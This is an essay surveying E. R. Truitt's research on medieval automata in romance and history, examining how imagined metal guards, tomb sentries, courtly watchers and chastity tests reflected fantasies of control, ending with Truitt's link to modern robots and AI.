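# E. R. Truitt on medieval automata as guards, judges and watchers of people

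## Truitt's work and what a medieval automaton was

Medieval automata were artificial people and animals that moved, or seemed to move, by themselves. Rulers in Baghdad and Constantinople owned some of them. Many more appeared only in literature, especially in romances, the stories of adventure and love that French poets wrote, mostly in verse, in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In these stories, golden archers guard the dead and metal figures correct the manners of courtiers. The poets described these automata long before anyone in western Europe could have built them.

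The historian of science E. R. Truitt brought this material together in *Medieval Robots* (2015), which Gulizia (2016) called the first survey of its kind in English in a review of the book. Truitt earned her doctorate at Harvard in 2007, taught history at Bryn Mawr College from 2008 and moved in 2020 to the University of Pennsylvania, where she is an associate professor of the history and sociology of science, according to *E. R. Truitt*, the University of Pennsylvania Press's author page. Her later work includes several essays on artificial intelligence, including a chapter in the collection *AI Narratives* (2020), and a second book, *Necessary Inventions*, on the thirteenth-century philosopher Roger Bacon, who wrote about machines that did not yet exist.

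*Medieval Robots* covers roughly the years 800 to 1450. Besson (2018), in *Les automates médiévaux, entre science & magie*, describes its six chapters as moving from travellers' reports to philosophy and romance, then to prophetic heads, the dead, the first machines that Westerners built, and clocks. Gulizia identifies three arguments that Truitt announces at the start. Automata pointed readers in the Latin West (the parts of Europe that followed the Roman Church and used Latin for scholarship) towards places beyond their own world. They stood on boundaries, such as the one between the living and the dead. They also made it hard to separate the natural from the artificial.

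### Definition and vocabulary

Truitt defines an automaton as a manufactured object that apparently moves or sustains itself and that imitates a natural form. The word "apparently" leaves the cause of the motion open, so a bronze man counts whether the mover is a demon, a weight, a draught of air or a servant pulling a string behind the wall. In *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, an article on the park of Hesdin in northern France, Truitt (2010) includes a troop of gesturing monkeys among the automata while allowing that hidden people may have worked them.

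The phrase "sustains itself" widens the class further. In later versions of the Troy story, by Guido delle Colonne and John Lydgate, a system of devices sends liquids through the corpse of the Trojan hero Hector and keeps it looking alive. The corpse does not get up or gesture, so it takes a broad definition to class it with a singing metal bird, but Truitt discusses both.

Medieval writers had no fixed word for these objects. The French poets often wrote *ymages*, "images", which could mean statues that moved or statues that did not. An entry of 1294–95 in the household accounts for Hesdin records payment for work on some "ymaginetes", and Truitt concedes that nobody can now tell what they were. Later entries use *engiens*, "contrivances", which covered plumbing and fountains as well as figures. "Automaton" is therefore Truitt's own category for sorting the evidence, and a twelfth-century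 reader might not have grouped Hector's corpse, a mechanical bird and a metal sentry together. "Robot" is even further from the language of the sources. Besson objects that a robot, strictly speaking, combines electronics and computing with a mechanical frame, though he adds that Truitt mostly uses "automaton" after the title.

Prophetic metal heads are a different type of automaton, because they answer questions and do not guard or watch anyone. *Celestial Divination and Arabic Science in Twelfth-Century England* (Truitt 2012) examines one such head, which William of Malmesbury credited to the scholar Gerbert of Aurillac.

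### What moved them, and who made them

The texts attribute the automata's power to demons, the stars, the hidden properties of natural substances, or mechanics, though the poets did not always choose between them.

Automata powered by demons are the easiest for a modern reader to recognise as magic. A sorcerer summons a spirit or taps its power, and the automaton works for as long as that power lasts. Truitt discusses automata of this sort in the *Roman de Thèbes* (1152–54), a French retelling of the war over the Greek city of Thebes, and notes that "once their power is broken, the automata can no longer function."

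Celestial power was more respectable. Astronomy was part of the quadrivium, the four mathematical subjects of the medieval curriculum, and many scholars believed that the heavens acted on things below. Someone who understood the sky might therefore draw on its influence or copy its motion. In the *Voyage de Charlemagne*, a mid-twelfth-century poem, Charlemagne visits a rival, King Hugo, in a Constantinople full of marvels. Wind turns Hugo's palace, but Truitt reads the turning as an imitation of the secrets of the heavens that Byzantine clerics study. The visiting Franks fall over, and Charlemagne gets the better of Hugo only later, through the miracle of a saint's relic.

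Science no longer uses the idea of hidden properties, but learned people in the Middle Ages believed that stones, herbs and metals had powers that nobody could infer from their look or feel. The standard example was a magnet's pull on iron. A jewel in one of these descriptions may therefore be a working part as well as a sign of expense. For example, the carbuncle in the tomb of the warrior queen Camille gives off light by its own nature, and an artificial archer stands ready to shoot it out.

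Some passages read almost like engineering. In the story of Tristran and Ysolt, Tristran is parted from Ysolt and commissions a statue of her. It has a coffer of herbs and gold where the heart should be, and tubes run from the coffer to the mouth so that the statue breathes out scented air. Truitt (2010) points out in *Fictions of life and death* that this follows the physiology of the time, which put the heart at the centre of breathing. Other passages mix mechanical and magical explanations, and the poets did not feel obliged to choose between them. In the poem *Aymeri de Narbonne*, the metal birds at the caliph's court are made by necromancy and powered by wind. In *Floire et Blancheflor* (about 1150–70), two statues speak "by magic", but only when air stirs in the tomb.

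This mixture of causes helps explain who builds the figures, since using a spirit or a star to move them takes rare skill learned from books. Truitt observes that the poets describe the objects in the language of lowly craft, though the makers are often "highly learned men". One of her articles takes its title from a line about three poets, wise doctors, who knew a great deal of necromancy. The Roman poet Virgil also came to be known as a sorcerer and inventor. The classic sources are John of Salisbury, writing around 1159, and Alexander Neckam, writing in the 1190s. Virgil's supposed inventions included a bronze fly that kept real flies away. Truitt notes that he gained this reputation only after appearing in several French romances on ancient subjects.

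Tristran is one exception to this pattern. He is neither a philosopher nor a magician, and he hires goldsmiths and other artisans from distant lands. Besson, summarising Truitt's fifth chapter, says that the maker changed from magician to craftsman once Westerners were building real machines. By about 1310, Jacques de Boulogne, a trained painter paid two *sous* a day, was in charge of the contrivances at Hesdin.

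### Real machines and imagined ones

Engineers in Alexandria began writing treatises on automata around the third century BCE, and scholars at the Abbasid court in Baghdad had the Greek handbooks in Arabic by the ninth century CE. In 807, the caliph Harun al-Rashid gave Charlemagne a brass water clock, and the Franks had nothing comparable to send back. According to the Frankish court annals, the clock sounded the hours by dropping little balls onto a cymbal, and twelve horsemen came out of twelve windows.

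Constantinople had the most famous machine of the period, the Throne of Solomon, which lifted the emperor into the air while bronze lions roared and artificial birds sang. Liudprand of Cremona, an Italian envoy, saw it in 949. He insisted that he was not astonished, since he had questioned earlier visitors, but he could explain the lifting gear only by comparing it to the timbers of a wine press. Gulizia finds a similar lack of wonder in the Byzantine manual of court ceremony, compiled a few years later, which does not explain how the throne rose. In Constantinople the throne was a routine part of government. Further east, the engineer al-Jazari (1136–1206) designed wheeled figures that served drinks to a ruler's guests. Truitt thinks craftsmen probably built these. She told *Omnia*, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that every ruler of the time had human servants, so a mechanical one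 was a way of showing off.

People in the Latin West "lacked the knowledge of how to make complex machines", Truitt writes in *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, and could not reproduce such objects until the late thirteenth century. But fictional automata multiplied there from about 1150, first in the *Roman de Thèbes* and the *Voyage de Charlemagne*, then in the *Roman d'Eneas*, with Camille's tomb, around 1160 and the *Roman de Troie*, with its golden figures in the Alabaster Chamber, around 1165. A history of Alexander the Great with several armed automata dates from about 1180. The poets mostly set their automata in antiquity or in the East, at Troy or Babylon or in India. This made some sense, because the real machines were in those lands. Origins' *Paleotechnic Machines in the Middle Ages* quotes Truitt describing the Latin picture of these lands as one of enormous wealth,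 ancient knowledge and "clever, talented, devious people".

According to Truitt, the first automata in the West were built at Hesdin in the 1290s for Robert II, Count of Artois. Robert had just spent seven years as regent in Sicily, where Christian and Muslim learning had mixed for two centuries, and the man he put in charge of the work at Hesdin came from southern Italy. Truitt thinks the idea is equally likely to have come from romances or from real Islamic-style gardens, and finds no document showing which.

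The evidence is a little less clear-cut than this date suggests. Gerbert built water-powered organs at Reims in the tenth century, and the craftsman Villard de Honnecourt drew mechanical devices in the second quarter of the thirteenth, perhaps with some knowledge of al-Jazari. But neither example is a working automaton, because the organs did not imitate living things and Villard's devices were drawings. That still leaves a gap of more than a century between the first French romances with automata and the monkeys at Hesdin. The people who wrote about automaton guards and judges in twelfth-century romances had heard of such machines and might have met a traveller who had seen one, but they could not have made one.

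### Fiction as evidence

Truitt puts these figures at the centre, though a history of technology might reasonably leave them out if nobody could build them. She argues that they belonged to medieval culture in written form as fully as the rude little pictures in the margins of manuscripts did. A romance from 1165 is evidence that a poet could imagine wanting a metal courtier and expected a court audience to understand the idea, but not that one ever existed.

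Because the automata in romances never had to work, they show people's wishes more clearly than real machines, which also reflect the limits of springs and water. *Fugitive Figures*, an article also on automata in Old French narrative, similarly notes that the most inventive creators of automata were "not smiths or illusionists or engineers, but writers". Truitt sees a desire for total control over something that serves in the jobs these writers gave their automata, and adds in the *Omnia* interview that the societies which imagined and built automata also used enslaved people as attendants, soldiers and labourers.

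Gulizia has doubts about how far this can go. Medieval poets trained in rhetoric liked to display their skill with set-piece descriptions of precious objects, sometimes hundreds of lines long, and he wonders whether many of the automata belong more to the history of that technique than to the history of machines. He also thinks that Truitt relies too heavily on French literary texts and misses some of their irony. This matters because a perfect guard in a comic scene may be a joke about rulers who want perfect guards. The same figures recur in many texts, but the poets borrowed from each other, so the recurrence does not settle the question. It does show that audiences in the courts of France and England went on enjoying the idea, which is enough to support a claim about what those audiences found attractive, though not about medieval people in general, most of whom never heard a romance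 read.

### Boundaries

Truitt argues that the automata in the stories police the boundaries of places and social groups, and that they also expose the boundaries between categories. In the plainest cases, they control who may enter a place. In a continuation of the *Perceval* story from about 1200, two automata at the tent of an eastern ruler called Alardin admit only virgins and noble youths.

Automata also blur other boundaries, and Truitt calls them "liminal objects", from the Latin for threshold, because they mark a boundary without falling on either side of it. Her most intricate example is the pair of statues in *Floire et Blancheflor*. Floire, a Muslim prince, loves Blancheflor, a Christian captive. His father disapproves, so he sells her to the emir of Babylon, tells Floire that she is dead and puts up a splendid false tomb. The tomb has marble statues of the couple that kiss and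 talk when the air moves, and the marble Blancheflor says that she loves Floire "more than any living thing". The lifeless statue imitates a living woman to comfort Floire for her death, although the audience knows that the real Blancheflor is still alive.

Truitt concludes that such figures make up a third category, "neither living nor dead", and that twelfth-century ideas of life were less settled than the words "living" and "dead" suggest. Ysolt's statue supports this, though the Anglo-Norman poem by Thomas of Britain survives only in fragments, and the complete description of the statue comes from an Old Norse translation of 1226. Its narrator says that anyone who looked at the figure would think there was life in all its limbs. But this remark describes a very good likeness and does not require anyone to doubt what being alive means. Tristran kisses the statue even though he knows that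 Ysolt is elsewhere.

Besson, who is otherwise hard on the book, finds this reading of automata in terms of boundaries very suggestive. In this reading, automata both enforce boundaries and blur them. These functions are nearly opposite, but they are compatible because the boundaries are different. Alardin's guards enforce the distinction between noble and common, or between virgin and not, and they blur the distinction between a person and a thing because they perceive who is in front of them and act on it but are not alive.

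## Guards at tombs, bridges and cities

A human gatekeeper notices that someone is coming, decides whether that person may pass, and then opens or bars the gate. An artificial guard can leave out a step, usually the decision. A mousetrap, for example, detects and acts, but it would close on a finger as well as a mouse. In *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, Truitt writes that sentries "keep watch and discern friend from foe", which requires all three steps, but many of the automata in the stories are closer to the mousetrap.

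### Camille's archer

In the *Roman d'Eneas*, the French retelling of Virgil's *Aeneid*, the warrior queen Camille dies in battle outside the city of Laurente. Her people carry the body home, and her knights, barons and townspeople watch over it in a temple for three months while builders prepare the tomb. The tomb is a tower that widens as it rises, and the body lies in the highest vault. After the burial, the builders block up the door and take down the walkways that led to it, and an artificial archer replaces the human watchers.

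Truitt's summary has the archer shoot at the glowing carbuncle itself, but in the poem the archer aims at a dove that holds up the light. The light comes from an oil lamp cut from a red stone, which will burn for ever unless someone breaks it or knocks it down. The lamp hangs over the coffin on a gold chain that runs through a pulley to a pillar, where the golden dove holds the other end in its beak. The archer stands opposite on a block of marble, with its bow drawn and its arrow pointing at the dove. A catch holds the bowstring back. If anyone blew on the catch, it would slip at once, the arrow would knock down the dove, the chain would break and the lamp would spill.

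So the archer detects a breath and acts on it without making a decision. It would respond in the same way to a robber, a mourner or perhaps a draught. The action is also odd, because the arrow goes nowhere near the intruder, and a thief who had brought a candle could continue.

The poet emphasizes that Camille's archer can aim with its bow bent forever, which no knight in the temple could have done. *Fugitive Figures* says the automata of romance have the durability and flawless aim to be "perpetual guards at the tombs of heroes". Camille's archer has both qualities, but it can act only once, because the poet mentions only one arrow and nobody to reset the catch.

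In *Fictions of life and death*, Truitt offers an explanation for the strange choice of target. Camille's embalmed body looks as it did in life and does not decay, so she is neither alive nor completely dead. In this reading, the light stands for the human spirit, and the archer protects Camille's in-between condition. That condition cannot last once a living person breathes in the tomb, so the light goes out.

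This explains the dove and the lamp better than a simple story about burglars would, but it fits some details of the poem less well. Vessels of balm beside the body already protect it, and the poet does not describe any change in the corpse when the lamp falls. The shot therefore ends the display of the body, and it is a stretch to say that it safeguards anything. Truitt also calls the tomb "chthonic", or belonging to the underworld, but the poet puts Camille at the top of a tower.

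The idea may also have a less symbolic source. William of Malmesbury, writing between 1125 and 1135, reported that people in Rome had found the ancient tomb of Pallas, another young warrior from the *Aeneid*, with a lamp still burning by his head. Neither wind nor water could put out the lamp, but it went out when someone made a hole under the flame with a stylus and let in air. A poet who knew this story would have needed to add only the archer to the hero's tomb and its everlasting lamp.

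### Other tombs

*Le roman automatique* (Collette 2024), a thesis on machines in French romance, identifies two main functions for automata at tombs, protection and commemoration. The marble statues of Floire and Blancheflor only commemorate. Moving air sets them off, as it does the archer in Camille's tomb, but a breath starts the spectacle at Blancheflor's tomb and ends it at Camille's. The king built Blancheflor's tomb for his son Floire to visit, so a guard that drove him away would have defeated its purpose.

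Tristran's hall of statues has figures of both kinds. Besides Ysolt's likeness, it has a statue of a giant on one side of the cave entrance and a copper lion that lashes its tail on the other. The giant and the lion look like guards, but they do nothing to stop Tristran, who goes in as often as he likes. They may deter only people who do not know they are harmless.

The *Roman d'Alexandre* (about 1180) describes a more serious attempt at protection in the tomb of the emir of Babylon. Two copper boys stand at the foot of the grave with heavy golden shields and hit each other with iron rods, like champions in a duel. No living thing has entered since the enchanters who made them left. Alexander has the work done so that nobody will come in and carry off the treasure, or boast of having done so after he is dead.

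He might prefer copper guards to human ones because a human guard shut in with a fortune has a motive to steal it, or to let in someone who will share it. The copper boys do not detect thieves. They fight constantly, whether or not anyone comes, and block the way because they are dangerous to walk past.

Collette points out that the guards defeat the tomb's other purpose, which is to preserve the emir's memory, by keeping everyone out. The tomb contains captioned paintings of his life, harps that play by themselves, and a slab that keeps his body from rotting, but nobody can enter the room, so the duel goes on without spectators.

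Truitt also cites Buddhist legends about north-eastern India in the fourth and third centuries BCE, in which an army of automata protects the relics of the Buddha. Versions survive in Sanskrit, Chinese, Tibetan and other languages. In one version, the *yantakaras*, the automaton makers of the Greek-speaking lands, keep their craft secret. A young man travels there in disguise, learns the craft, and takes it home to build the guards.

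Truitt tells this story to show how closely other peoples associated robots with the Greeks, and does not explain what sets the guards off or whether they can recognise a pilgrim. Robot guards are appealing because relics need protection for much longer than any soldier lives. But the theft in the story casts doubt on the idea of a perfect guard, since a disguise was enough to get past the *yantakaras*, who were also guarding something. The legend includes robot assassins too, so the knowledge used to protect the relics can also be used to kill.

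### Bridges and gates

A guard at a tomb can keep everyone out once the mourners have gone, but a guard at a bridge or gate has more need to choose whom to let through, because people have to use it.

Alexander meets two golden guards at a bridge in India. One is tall and thin and the other is short and fat. The bridge leads to a forest of perpetual spring, where young women never age. When the guards hear the shouting of Alexander's army, they each pick up a mallet and block the way. They get their power from two written charms that a learned man placed above them.

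Collette notices that these are the only guards in the romances she studied who are not already swinging their weapons when the hero arrives. They seem to listen, and to have been doing something else beforehand, which makes them slightly more human. But the noise may simply trigger them, as the breath triggers Camille's archer. Nobody in Alexander's army tries to talk to them, and Collette compares them to a wall, which it would be useless to bargain with. An army's war cries are a better sign of hostility than a puff of air, so the guards would probably make fewer mistakes than the archer. But the poet does not show them letting a friend across, so there is no reason to think they can recognize one.

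The copper knights in the prose *Lancelot* (1215–35) are simpler, because they strike constantly and so do not need to detect Lancelot. He has captured a castle called the Dolorous Guard but still has to free it from enchantment, and his search takes him through a chapel into a cave. Two knights of cast copper stand at a doorway there, each with a steel sword that two men could hardly lift. They strike so fast that nothing can pass without taking a blow.

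The *Perlesvaus*, a Grail romance from the first half of the thirteenth century, shows that such guards are a risk to their owner because they work equally well for whoever controls the gate. Two men made by necromancy stand at the gate of the Castle of the Copper Bull, already swinging their clubs when the hero, Perlesvaus, arrives. He takes the castle and forces its unbelieving inhabitants to walk under the clubs, and the guards keep swinging. Collette concludes that they make no distinction between attackers and the people they are supposed to protect.

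### How heroes get past

Truitt writes that artificial sentries never tire and "cannot be suborned", but "can sometimes be overcome". The romances support the first two points, since no hero waits for a metal guard to fall asleep or tries to bribe it. Heroes seldom beat one in a fair fight, but they have other ways to get past it.

Alexander relies on the old man guiding him, who uses his own magic to make the golden guards collapse before any fighting starts. The guards' power came from a learned man's writing, so it is fitting that another learned man defeats them. Any guard that works by secret knowledge is safe only from people who know less than its maker.

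Lancelot first relies on his shield, holding it over himself as he walks under the swords. The copper knights strike as they were built to do, but the blow lands on the shield. A human guard would have seen this and tried something else, but the copper knights can make only one movement.

After beating the automata at the doorway, Lancelot defeats a man with an axe and takes two keys from the hand of a copper maiden. One key opens a copper pillar and the other a chest, from which a whirlwind of devils bursts. When the devils leave, the automata they had been moving fall down. This second victory over the guards also helps others, because the next person through the doorway will not need a shield.

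Other guards give way to a hero who is destined or worthy to pass. A copper figure with an axe stands over the gate of the Dolorous Guard, and it falls when the man destined to conquer the castle arrives. The clubmen of the *Perlesvaus* cannot harm the hero because he is such a good knight. In the same romance, copper crossbowmen guard the land of the Fisher King, the keeper of the Grail. Gawain does not dare approach them on his first visit, but they vanish once he completes a quest and proves himself worthy to enter.

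It makes more sense to place the decision with God or destiny, which switches the guard off for the right man, than with the guard itself. The figure over the gate gives up when its future conqueror arrives, whereas a sentry that recognised him would have every reason to strike. The guards need no judgement for this, although they look as if they can recognise people.

Collette suggests that such scenes are meant to show how a knight differs from an automaton that copies him. The automaton swings a sword harder and faster than he can, so he cannot win by fighting better. He has to show that he is more than a fighter, which for a medieval Christian meant having a soul and a faith to defend. This reading fits the *Perlesvaus* well, since it is religious throughout, but is less convincing for Alexander, a pagan whose guide simply has stronger magic.

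The guards also lose for the simple reason that the story has to go on. Alexander must cross the bridge for the audience to hear about the women in the forest. Nobody in the plot needs to get into Camille's tomb or the emir's, and the guards there stay unbeaten. The defeats are therefore weak evidence that people distrusted artificial guards. How the guards are beaten is more revealing, because a poet who needed the hero to win could have let him hack the guard to pieces. The poets mostly chose instead to have someone who understood the guard, or a higher power, defeat it.

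### Virgil's alarm for Rome

A city must also guard against enemies who may be hundreds of miles away. In the *Eneas*, a mirror on top of Camille's tower shows enemies approaching by land or sea, so that her people can prepare and nobody can easily surprise them. But the mirror only extends the view, so someone still has to stay awake to watch it and be able to tell an enemy fleet from a merchant one.

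The statues that medieval writers credited to Virgil also kept watch. According to Truitt, each of these moving wooden figures represented a province of the Roman Empire and held a bell, which rang if the province threatened to revolt. A bronze horseman then pointed towards the danger. Unlike a governor or spy posted in a province, a wooden statue in Rome could not join the rebels.

These statues come much closer than Camille's archer to telling friend from foe. A simple catch can respond to a physical event such as a breath or a shout. A threatened revolt depends partly on what people intend, so the statues have to distinguish a province that is about to rebel from one that is only grumbling. The automata at Alardin's tent make a similar judgement about individual visitors. In both cases the storyteller gives the figure this knowledge, and no mechanism explains it.

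The alarm also differs from the other guards in that it does not hit or shoot anyone. It indicates which province is disloyal, and the emperor still has to send soldiers in the direction the horseman points. If the bell is wrong, the soldiers will march against a loyal province.

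## Machines that watch and judge people

Virgil's alarm statues watched over whole provinces, but other automata watched individuals. Medieval writers credited some of them with knowing a visitor's manners, sexual history or religion. A gatekeeper watches people, judges them against a rule and enforces the verdict. Some automata do all three, while others leave part of the work to people.

### The Alabaster Chamber

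The Alabaster Chamber comes from the *Roman de Troie*, by the poet Benoît de Sainte-Maure. Sunderland, in *Emotions, History and Presence in Benoît de Sainte-Maure’s Roman de Troie*, thinks Benoît's first audience was probably the court of Henry II of England. About halfway through the poem, a crossbow bolt hits Hector in the face, and he spends fifteen days recovering in the chamber, which has alabaster walls. King Priam had given it to Paris and Helen as a wedding present. Each corner has a pillar with a figure on top, and the four figures are two young women and two young men. Zumbo (2025), in *«Qui esguarde la grant merveille»*, quotes nearly all of the description, which is about three hundred lines long.

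The smaller of the two young women holds a mirror that shows all visitors exactly how they look. Ladies use it to check their cloaks, wimples and brooches, and fix whatever does not suit them. The mirror also shows their bearing and expression, so hardly anyone there is blamed for a silly look or laugh. Visitors compare what they see with a standard they already know and correct themselves, without the figure judging them.

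The other young woman is an acrobat, which dances and tumbles on its pillar and juggles four knives. On a golden table in front of it, the acrobat sets a crowd of little figures moving, including fighting bears, ships at sea, horned men and flying serpents. It ignores the audience but still controls them to some extent. People forget what they were thinking or saying, and can hardly leave the room until the show is over.

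One of the young men plays twelve instruments, better than King David could, and scatters fresh flowers on the floor. The music takes away pain, which is useful in Hector's sickroom, and keeps wicked thoughts and foolish desires out of people's heads. It also covers conversation, so people can talk aloud about love and other secrets without anyone overhearing. Because the music works on everyone who hears it, the musician does not need to find out who has wicked thoughts.

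The other young man, who does the judging, looks at the people in the room and shows each of them by signs what they should do and what they most need. Even if seven hundred people were present, each would receive a separate message, and Benoît insists that nobody else, himself included, could understand it. The figure also lets visitors know when to leave and keeps them from being tiresome or rude. It holds a topaz censer whose scent cures pain and wards off foolish thoughts.

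The figure watches and judges courtiers from the top of a pillar, but they have to correct faults such as a crooked cloak themselves. Benoît nevertheless says that nobody in the room could be foolish or ill-mannered, and he calls it a marvel that anyone could build such a thing. He does not give an example of a sign or say what would happen to a courtier who ignored one.

Truitt mentions four golden figures in the Omnia interview and "six golden automata, including four androids" in the later essay. Both counts are defensible, since the other two automata are a golden eagle and a horned satyr that belong to the musician's flower display. The satyr throws a ball at the eagle, the eagle takes off, and the wind from its wings withers the flowers so that the musician can scatter new ones. The total would be much higher if it included the little figures on the acrobat's table.

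Of the four human figures, only the one that makes signs watches people, and the eagle and the satyr have nothing to do with surveillance. Calling the human figures "golden" is also doubtful, because Benoît says the eagle is gold but describes the young men and women as coloured.

A fourteenth-century miniature in a Paris manuscript shows two musicians, a figure with a censer and another making hand signals, according to a caption in Art History PI's *Medieval Robots*. In the poem, the figure with the censer also makes the signals.

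### Who benefits from the Chamber

Truitt writes that the androids patrol the entire Trojan court for lapses in dress, manner, speech and even thought. In her view, this lets everyone relax, courtiers because neither they nor anyone else will commit a faux pas, and rulers because none of their courtiers is spreading false information or plotting against them.

Benoît's poem supports what Truitt says about the courtiers. He writes that people who used the mirror felt surer of themselves and worried much less. The secret signs would help in the same way, because everyone at court watched everyone else, and a private warning would let a courtier correct bad manners before a rival noticed.

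What Truitt says about the rulers has much less support. The figure gives its verdict only to the person concerned, and Benoît does not describe any report to Priam. The room would suit conspirators very well, because the music lets people exchange secrets safely and the alabaster walls let those inside see out while nobody outside can see in. The figures stand on pillars in this room, which belongs to Paris and Helen, and do not patrol the court.

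The best evidence for Truitt's view is the music and incense that drive out wicked thoughts. If these include thoughts of treason, Priam needs no informer in the room, but the Chamber would be preventing treason rather than watching for it. Benoît does not mention treason here, and moves straight from wicked thoughts to the pleasure people take in talking privately about love. Nor does the Chamber save Troy. Aeneas and Antenor both change sides, as Sunderland notes, and Benoît remarks that the incense would have lasted until Judgement Day if the Greeks had not taken the city.

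Haniford, in *Medieval Automata*, reads the scene more kindly. The statues have superhuman knowledge, but they benefit the court by collaborating with the people they watch towards a shared aim of "aesthetic perfection". This reading fits the mirror very well, because the mirror achieves nothing unless somebody looks into it and makes an adjustment, and it also fits the signalling figure, which depends on courtiers to act on its advice.

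"Collaborating" is too generous a word for what happens in the rest of the room, though. The music changes visitors' thoughts without their agreement, and the acrobat can keep them there when the signalling figure would be telling them to leave. Visitors don't choose the rules either, but they may not mind, since the rules are those of polite society and they presumably want to belong to it. Zumbo compares the signalling figure to a cross between a servant and a museum guard, which seems about right, because a museum guard may help visitors but still expects them to leave at closing time.

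The figure therefore enforces a code of manners more than it serves a ruler. Benoît exempts no one from its attention, so Paris and Helen would receive signs in their own room. But the code favours a class, since the Old French word for an ill-mannered person, *vilain*, also meant a peasant, and the figure keeps everyone in the Chamber from behaving like one. This gives some support to Truitt's broader claim that automata police the boundaries of social groups, even though the plotting courtiers she describes are missing from the scene.

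### Tests of hidden facts

Some automata detect things that nobody can see. The two at Alardin's tent, in the *Perceval* continuation, watch, judge and enforce, since they turn away everyone except virgins and noble youths. Truitt says that they constrain "class and morality at the same time". In her summary, women qualify by their sexual history and men by their birth. A human doorkeeper would have to rely on clothes, reputation or the visitor's word, all of which could be misleading.

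In the later essay, Truitt mentions an artificial musician whose music revealed to every visitor whether a woman coming in was a virgin. This may well be one of Alardin's automata, since both accounts involve a test of virginity at an entrance. The match is unconfirmed because Truitt does not name the story in the essay and does not mention an instrument in the earlier account of the tent. The consequences for the woman also differ, since Alardin's guards turn her away, while the musician's playing reveals her secret to everyone.

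The metal head of Tábara also exposed people. Alonso Tostado, a fifteenth-century Spanish theologian, wrote that it could identify any Jew nearby, "even if he was not known by anyone" (in the translation Haniford quotes). The people around it could then decide what to do with the information. Whereas a secret sign in the Alabaster Chamber helped a courtier fit in, the head took away the secrecy that allowed a Jew to live or travel among Christians unnoticed.

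Haniford argues that imagined technologies like this one make social classifications seem natural, and sees a similar appeal to public safety in the marketing of preventative policing. Being Jewish is a matter of family, community and belief. If a piece of metal can detect it without asking questions, it starts to look like a physical property, like iron's response to a magnet. The same applies to noble birth at Alardin's tent. A guard that can sense nobility implies that there is something in a nobleman to sense, which flatters an audience of nobles.

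The Mouth of Truth is a stone face in the porch of a church in Rome. The art historian Fabio Barry believes that it was originally a drain cover, according to the University of St Andrews' *The “Mouth of Truth” speaks*. In the legend Truitt describes, Virgil made it to discover a woman's sexual history. It would examine her without a human judge and bite off her fingers if she was not chaste.

In other versions the Mouth bites liars, and a woman finds a way to beat the test. In the version ItalyGuides tells, a Roman noble accuses his wife of adultery and makes her take it. Her lover kisses her in front of the crowd. She pretends not to know him and calls him a madman, and the crowd chases him away. She then puts her hand in the Mouth and says that she has never kissed any man except her husband and that poor madman. This is true, so the Mouth does not bite.

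The age of this story is uncertain. ItalyGuides suggests that the legend goes back to Roman times, but Italy4.me's *The Mouth of Truth in Rome* puts the wife's trick in the fifteenth century. The later date fits better with Turismo Roma, which dates the name "Mouth of Truth" to 1485.

The trick works because the husband wants to know whether his wife has been unfaithful, but the Mouth tests only whether her statement is true, and she chooses the statement. If it could detect her sexual history directly, as it does in Truitt's version, no wording would save her. A suspicious human judge might also have caught her by asking a second question about the madman. The audience can enjoy the husband's defeat, but the wife is still guilty, and the story mocks the test without denying that a husband may impose one.

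Truitt attributes the interest in chastity partly to the importance of noble blood. Titles and land passed down through families, and a husband could not prove that his wife's children were his. His own affairs did not put another man's child in line for his title, which helps to explain why the machines test women's chastity and not men's. Descent mattered greatly in practice. When Robert II of Artois died in 1302, his daughter Mahaut inherited the county, including Hesdin, because of her closeness to him in blood, though Truitt notes that she repeatedly had to defend her claim in court against her nephew.

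Inheritance only partly explains these tests. A noble family with a daughter to marry off would not want a musician to tell the whole court that she was no longer a virgin. Truitt also sees in the stories a belief that women's sexual behaviour has to be controlled and a failure to treat women as "autonomous, fully human beings". These attitudes better explain the public shaming and the bitten fingers, which are not needed to establish who a child's father is.

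### The gallery at Hesdin

The automata at Hesdin were real, and in Mahaut's time they were mostly a spectacle. In the household accounts, Truitt finds records of monkeys covered in badger skin, gilded wooden birds that spouted water, and a mechanical king that gestured. In 1314 the monkeys received horns, which made them look like satyrs or demons. Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy from 1419 to 1467, overhauled the park in the mid-fifteenth century and added many new devices.

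As guests walked through a long gallery, Philip's machines soaked them, covered them with dirt and flour, beat them with sticks and called them names. The duke or his proxies watched unseen. Someone also operated jets of water "to wet the ladies from below" while the duke watched. Truitt connects these jets with the chastity tests, as part of a medieval combination of sex and surveillance.

The real machines did much less than the imaginary ones. They could drench or hit guests, but they could not tell whether a woman was a virgin or a man was a nobleman. Duke Philip and his proxies did the watching, and with the jets, at least, a person at the controls could choose the moment and the victim. The machines let Philip hit people without being in the room, but he had not handed over any judgement to them.

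It is also hard to say what the duke was judging. Truitt writes that the guests "found themselves tested", but they would get wet however well they behaved. Perhaps the duke wanted to see who could keep their temper, or perhaps he thought it was funny. *The Restless Clock*, a history of ideas about living things and machines, says that real automata of the late medieval and early modern periods often attacked trespassers, "mostly in good fun". The guests may have laughed too, but a courtier who depended on Philip's favour could hardly complain or treat him the same way.

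In one of his sharpest criticisms of *Medieval Robots*, Besson complains that Truitt quotes the description of this gallery and then paraphrases it without offering any solid analysis. He cannot see how automata that wet courtiers "expose the gap between the high and the low culture", as the book claims, and he adds that Truitt defines neither kind of culture.

The later essay answers part of this complaint. Truitt no longer relies on the distinction between high and low culture, and she gives a better reason for taking the gallery seriously: a powerful man secretly watched his guests and had some of his devices aimed at women. But she still mostly lists what the machines did, without explaining what the duke hoped to learn or whether a guest who took the soaking badly suffered for it afterwards. Without such evidence, the gallery clearly shows a ruler humiliating his guests for entertainment,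 but whether it counts as surveillance is much less certain.

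## From medieval stories to Truitt's view of AI

Truitt turns to artificial intelligence in the same essay that describes Philip's gallery, which appears in *The Love Makers*, a book Aifric Campbell edited in 2021. The essay starts long before the Middle Ages, with Homer's poems. In them, golden handmaidens that can think and speak help the god Hephaestus at his forge, and ships obey their captains perfectly and avoid obstacles on their own. Talos, a bronze giant that patrols the shores of Crete, appears around 400 BCE. Truitt observes that they all exist to serve someone more powerful, and that they lack autonomy even if they have minds.

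Truitt connects these figures and their medieval successors to the present. Rulers have to trust other people to guard their gates, watch their courtiers and serve their wine. In theory, an artificial figure would do these jobs better because it never makes mistakes, gets tired or takes bribes, and it does not complain of ill treatment or ask for its freedom. Truitt writes that such servants embody "a fantasy of total control, perfect obedience, and absolute power". She concludes that both the imaginary machines and real robots and AI serve people who are already powerful.

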